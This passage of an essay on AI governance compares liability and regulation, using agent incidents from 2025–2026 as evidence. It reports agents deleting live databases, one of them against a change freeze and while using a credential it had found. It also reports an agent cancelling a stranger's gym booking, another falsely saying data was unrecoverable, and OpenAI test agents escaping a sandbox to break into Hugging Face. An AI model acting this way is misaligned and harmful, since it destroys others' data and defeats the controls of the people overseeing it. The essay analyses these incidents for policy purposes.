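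The administrative costs of a liability system arise mainly after someone has been harmed, while regulators must also pay to inspect safe companies. Inspecting every business that uses an agent would be extremely expensive, but inspecting only the few laboratories that build the most powerful models would cost little compared with the harm those models might cause.

Liability is therefore a reasonable main tool for losses like the one in the running case, ideally with compulsory insurance for firms that couldn't pay for them. The argument for regulation is much stronger for catastrophes.

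In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues that liability addresses the basic problem directly because it makes companies pay for the risks they impose on others. A regulator may also require the wrong gate. But Weil's concession about disasters without warning covers the cases where a mistake would be worst, and regulation can at least act in those.

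The two approaches can also correct each other's faults. Under safety rules alone, a company that obeys every rule doesn't pay for the harm its agents still cause, so it may run too many of them. Strict liability would make it pay for that harm, up to what it could pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone.

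### Audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that it also covers protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems.

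The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

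An audit can find a missing gate before anyone is hurt, which is useful whether or not the company could pay for a disaster. Audits could also make liability work better. If a laboratory ignored an auditor's warning that its agents could escape a sandbox, a victim would have good evidence of negligence, and perhaps of the recklessness that punitive damages require. Insurers could use the findings to set premiums.

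But a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court even if the auditor missed something important. The companies choose and pay their auditors, which is the conflict of interest Zeltser saw in the certification of agents. An audit of a model developer also won't show which credential a firm gave its coding agent. Small developers and foreign laboratories, which may be the least able to pay for harm, haven't signed.

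The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. To prevent disasters, the most useful change would be to let a public authority delay a release until the company has fixed the problems the auditor found. Under the voluntary version, a laboratory can learn from the audit that its sandbox is weak and release the model anyway.

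## What agent incidents since 2025 show about payment and control

Four well-documented incidents since July 2025 offer a rough test of whether the party that pays for an agent's harm is the one that restricts the agent most. In three of them, a company tightened a control soon afterwards, although no court had ordered it to pay and someone else had borne much of the loss.

### Two deleted databases

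In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, it did this during a freeze on changes and after eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it by hand.

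Replit's apps used a single database for both testing and live data, and Replit had given the agent permission to write to it. Lemkin hadn't known this, and SaaStr says the mistake may have been partly its own.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble", according to NDTV. Within 72 hours he also announced that Replit would give every app separate test and live databases and keep the agent in the test one by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that developers must now move changes into the live database themselves. Replit says the agent can still see live data for most apps, but only through a read-only copy. These restrictions work even if the agent ignores its instructions. A refund to one customer is small compared with the cost of changing how every app stores its data, so it can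 hardly be the reason for the change.

The second deletion, in April 2026, is closer to the running case. PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. It kept its data with a hosting company called Railway and used a Cursor coding agent that ran on an Anthropic model. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent hit a credential problem during a routine task in a test copy of the system. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using another credential it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too.

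The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars that the rental businesses had no record of. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In the running case, the firm could have prevented the deletion by limiting what the agent's credential allowed. Crane had created the credential to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. He says Railway didn't offer credentials limited to particular tasks. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a credential to one project, but concedes that the creation process made the most powerful kind the easiest to choose. A deployer may therefore have less control in practice than its settings suggest.

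Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups. It restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. It also changed its software to delay deletions requested by programs for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions from its website. Railway (2026) said it made the change after seeing an agent delete a live database.

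PocketOS and its customers bore the cost of the lost weekend. Crane contacted lawyers, but no claim against Railway, Cursor or Anthropic seems to have become public. Railway, the host, added the new gate, although it had neither built the agent nor chosen to use it. Neither Crane nor Railway mentions any change by Cursor, whose product had carried out the deletion despite standing instructions against destructive commands. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

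Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't mention an agent, and the two cases may have differed technically. But Railway changed its software only after Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views.

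### A stranger on a waitlist

An Australian named Andrew used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude to book popular fitness classes. The agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, he asked the agent whether it could move him up. It replied that it had already removed the person at the top of the list while testing what it could do. Andrew told it to undo this, but it couldn't (The Next Web, *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*).

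Andrew had let the agent act for him at the gym, but he couldn't give it power over other people's places. The agent could cancel them because the booking software didn't check whether a cancellation came from the person who held the place. That check would have stopped any agent or human from cancelling someone else's place.

The Australian broadcaster ABC, which broke the story in August 2026, reported that the first cancellation came before Andrew asked to move up, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first. The order could matter in court because a user who asks for something that no legitimate feature provides is easier to blame than one who only wants a booking.

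The stranger lost a place in the queue. Nobody appears to have told them, and no report mentions compensation. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that the user, the designer of the agent software, the model developer and the operator of the booking system could all be liable. Suing would cost far more than a fitness class is worth, so none of the four has much reason to fear a lawsuit.

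No one has announced a new gate either. Andrew had the agent email the booking company's developers a description of the flaw. The company told the ABC that it doesn't discuss security matters, so it may have fixed the flaw quietly. Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), responded to the story with advice that carries no penalties. It advised people to review and approve what their agents do, and online services to check who is making a request.

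### One company with every gate

The earlier failures could be blamed on divided control. Replit's customer couldn't see how the databases worked, and Crane couldn't change Railway's software. But in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents and deployed them itself, so it could have added any gate without anyone else's permission.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and left off the safeguards it uses in its products, relying on a sealed-off test environment to contain them. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test (OpenAI (2026)).

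They reached five customer datasets, some internal credentials and a database, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it released. Its staff worked around the clock to respond, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models for cyber defence. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any payment.

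OpenAI had the authority to install a sandbox, but the gate failed partly because the agents used a software flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. Liability can give a company a reason to search harder for such flaws, but it can't guarantee that the company will find them before a capable model does.

OpenAI had some warning from two earlier problems, which its technical report describes. In May, agents used internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with each other, and in early July they caused an outage (OpenAI). The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. A Reuters investigation, which Smith lists in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the discovery took a week. Monitoring that takes days to raise an alarm does little to stop agents before they cause harm.

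Incentives may have contributed too. OpenAI benefited from fast, realistic tests, while Hugging Face bore much of the harm when one went wrong. OpenAI said afterwards that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". A company can therefore control every safeguard and still lack sufficient reason to use them when others bear some of the loss.

Even full liability might not have led OpenAI to improve its containment. Suppose the breach cost Hugging Face $5 million, and better containment would have cost OpenAI $20 million in delayed research. OpenAI would have saved money by skipping the containment, even if it had been certain to cause the breach and pay for it. That choice would be sensible if $5 million were the whole risk, but the breach also revealed a risk of much worse harm. This makes the breach a good candidate for the damages Weil proposes for near misses.

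Anthropic and Meta had similar failures while testing their own models, so OpenAI's failure is hard to attribute to bad luck alone. According to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations, and Meta disclosed that a model had hacked another company after a "misconfiguration".

### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

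OpenAI announced stricter controls on 21 July, the day it accepted responsibility. It also deactivated the unreleased research model involved and restricted access to it. Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that in August OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments.

A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how a research model gained limited internet access, after which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI already had strong reasons to contain its models after the first pause, so this lapse is good evidence that motivation alone isn't enough to keep models contained.

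The rules that OpenAI described in November are much stricter:

- Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access.
- Its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

These gates address the faults that the breach exposed. A company that relied only on its sandbox would have no other protection if an unknown flaw made it fail. A fast way to stop the agents would limit the damage, but only if somebody noticed the problem and gave the order.

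Two pauses in two months probably cost OpenAI more than compensating Hugging Face would have, though neither company has published the figures needed to check this. If so, OpenAI spent more on prevention than the law required it to pay for the harm.

### The legal response to the breach

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He also thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A victim that works with the company that harmed it may prefer cooperation to a lawsuit, which lowers the damages the company should expect.

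Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Such a request keeps evidence available in case a state later sues under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws, but it is not an accusation. Alabama's attorney general also opened an inquiry, according to Rosanes.

Lawsuits were only a possibility when Tucker wrote in late September. No claim, settlement or judgment over the breach appears to have become public by early December 2026.

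A claim would probably have to rely on negligence, since prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Hugging Face would then have to show that OpenAI was careless in its testing, monitoring or safeguards. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as they might if a self-driving car ran a red light. An agent that leaves a sealed environment and breaks into another company might justify a similar inference.

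The warnings in May and early July would help such a claim. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that accountability will depend on what the companies knew and which guardrails they had. OpenAI could reply that odd behaviour inside its own network didn't make a break-in at another company foreseeable, but that argument will be harder to make if there is another break-in.

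### Who paid and who tightened the gates

| Incident | Source of the agent's access | Who bore the loss | Payment reported | Gate tightened afterwards | Legal pressure reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit's default settings | Lemkin, in lost time | Replit promised a refund | Replit separated test and live data | None |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS's credential, with powers set by Railway | PocketOS and its customers | None | Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours | Crane contacted lawyers |
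| Fitness class, 2026 | Andrew's instructions and a flaw in the booking software | A stranger on the waitlist | None | None announced | None |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None granted; OpenAI's agents broke in | Hugging Face, and OpenAI through its pauses | None | OpenAI tightened containment and monitoring | Requests from state attorneys general |

These incidents fit poorly with the prediction that whoever pays for the harm will gate agents most strictly. Replit and Railway paid little for the harm and still changed their products for every customer. PocketOS lost more than Railway did, but it couldn't have added the 48-hour delay itself. In these cases, a party's ability to install a gate predicts whether it tightened one much better than the size of its loss does.

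Fear of losing customers is the obvious reason for what those companies did. After the deletion, Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again. Other Railway customers read Crane's post and asked what the company would change, as sungkhum did in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* When a customer leaves, the company loses years of fees, and a liability cap doesn't limit that loss.

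Lost sales can give a system provider a reason to build an approval step when liability alone does not. In the earlier example, a $30,000 approval step saved the provider only $3,000 a year because its liability was capped at $100,000. If a deletion would also cost the provider $1 million in lost sales, the step would save $33,000 a year and be worth building. But the provider loses those sales only if customers hear about the deletion. If one deletion in ten became public, the step would save only $6,000 a year, and the provider would leave it out.

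A company may also tighten controls on an agent because an incident has raised its estimate of the risk. Suppose a firm that bears the whole $2 million loss from a database deletion thinks the yearly chance of one is 1%, and an approval step would prevent three quarters of deletions. The step would save an expected $15,000 a year, less than it would cost, so the firm doesn't build it. Then an agent deletes a database, and the firm raises its estimate to 4%. The expected saving is now $60,000 a year, although the firm's liability and reputation haven't changed.

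Railway's two deletions suggest that the company wasn't responding only to what it had learned about the risk. The first had already shown that a single request could permanently destroy a customer's data, but Railway introduced the delay only after millions of people had read about the second. Its chief executive said that the improvements he was discussing with Crane were already in development, so publicity may have done more to speed up some of the work than to prompt it. The causes are harder to separate at OpenAI, because the company learned from the breach how capable its agents were at the same time as it came under scrutiny from reporters, outside investigators and state officials.

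Fear of damages could have influenced any of these companies without leaving public evidence. Lawyers advise in private, and companies often keep the terms of settlements confidential. Lawsuits can also arrive years later, as Tesla's did. The lack of a judgment by December 2026 therefore shows that companies can tighten gates before any court makes them pay, but it doesn't prove that liability had no effect.

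The sample also favours publicity as an explanation, since these four cases are well documented because they attracted attention. Rosanes notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents from the major developers by May 2026, and few of those became well known. If fear of liability persuaded a company to restrict its agent from the start, there may have been no incident to report. Four incidents can't show how often that happens, or whether a law that reliably made companies pay would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

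Small losses to strangers may escape both kinds of pressure. Andrew's story spread around the world, but the person he displaced had no contract with OpenClaw or Anthropic to cancel, and apparently didn't know there was anything to complain about.
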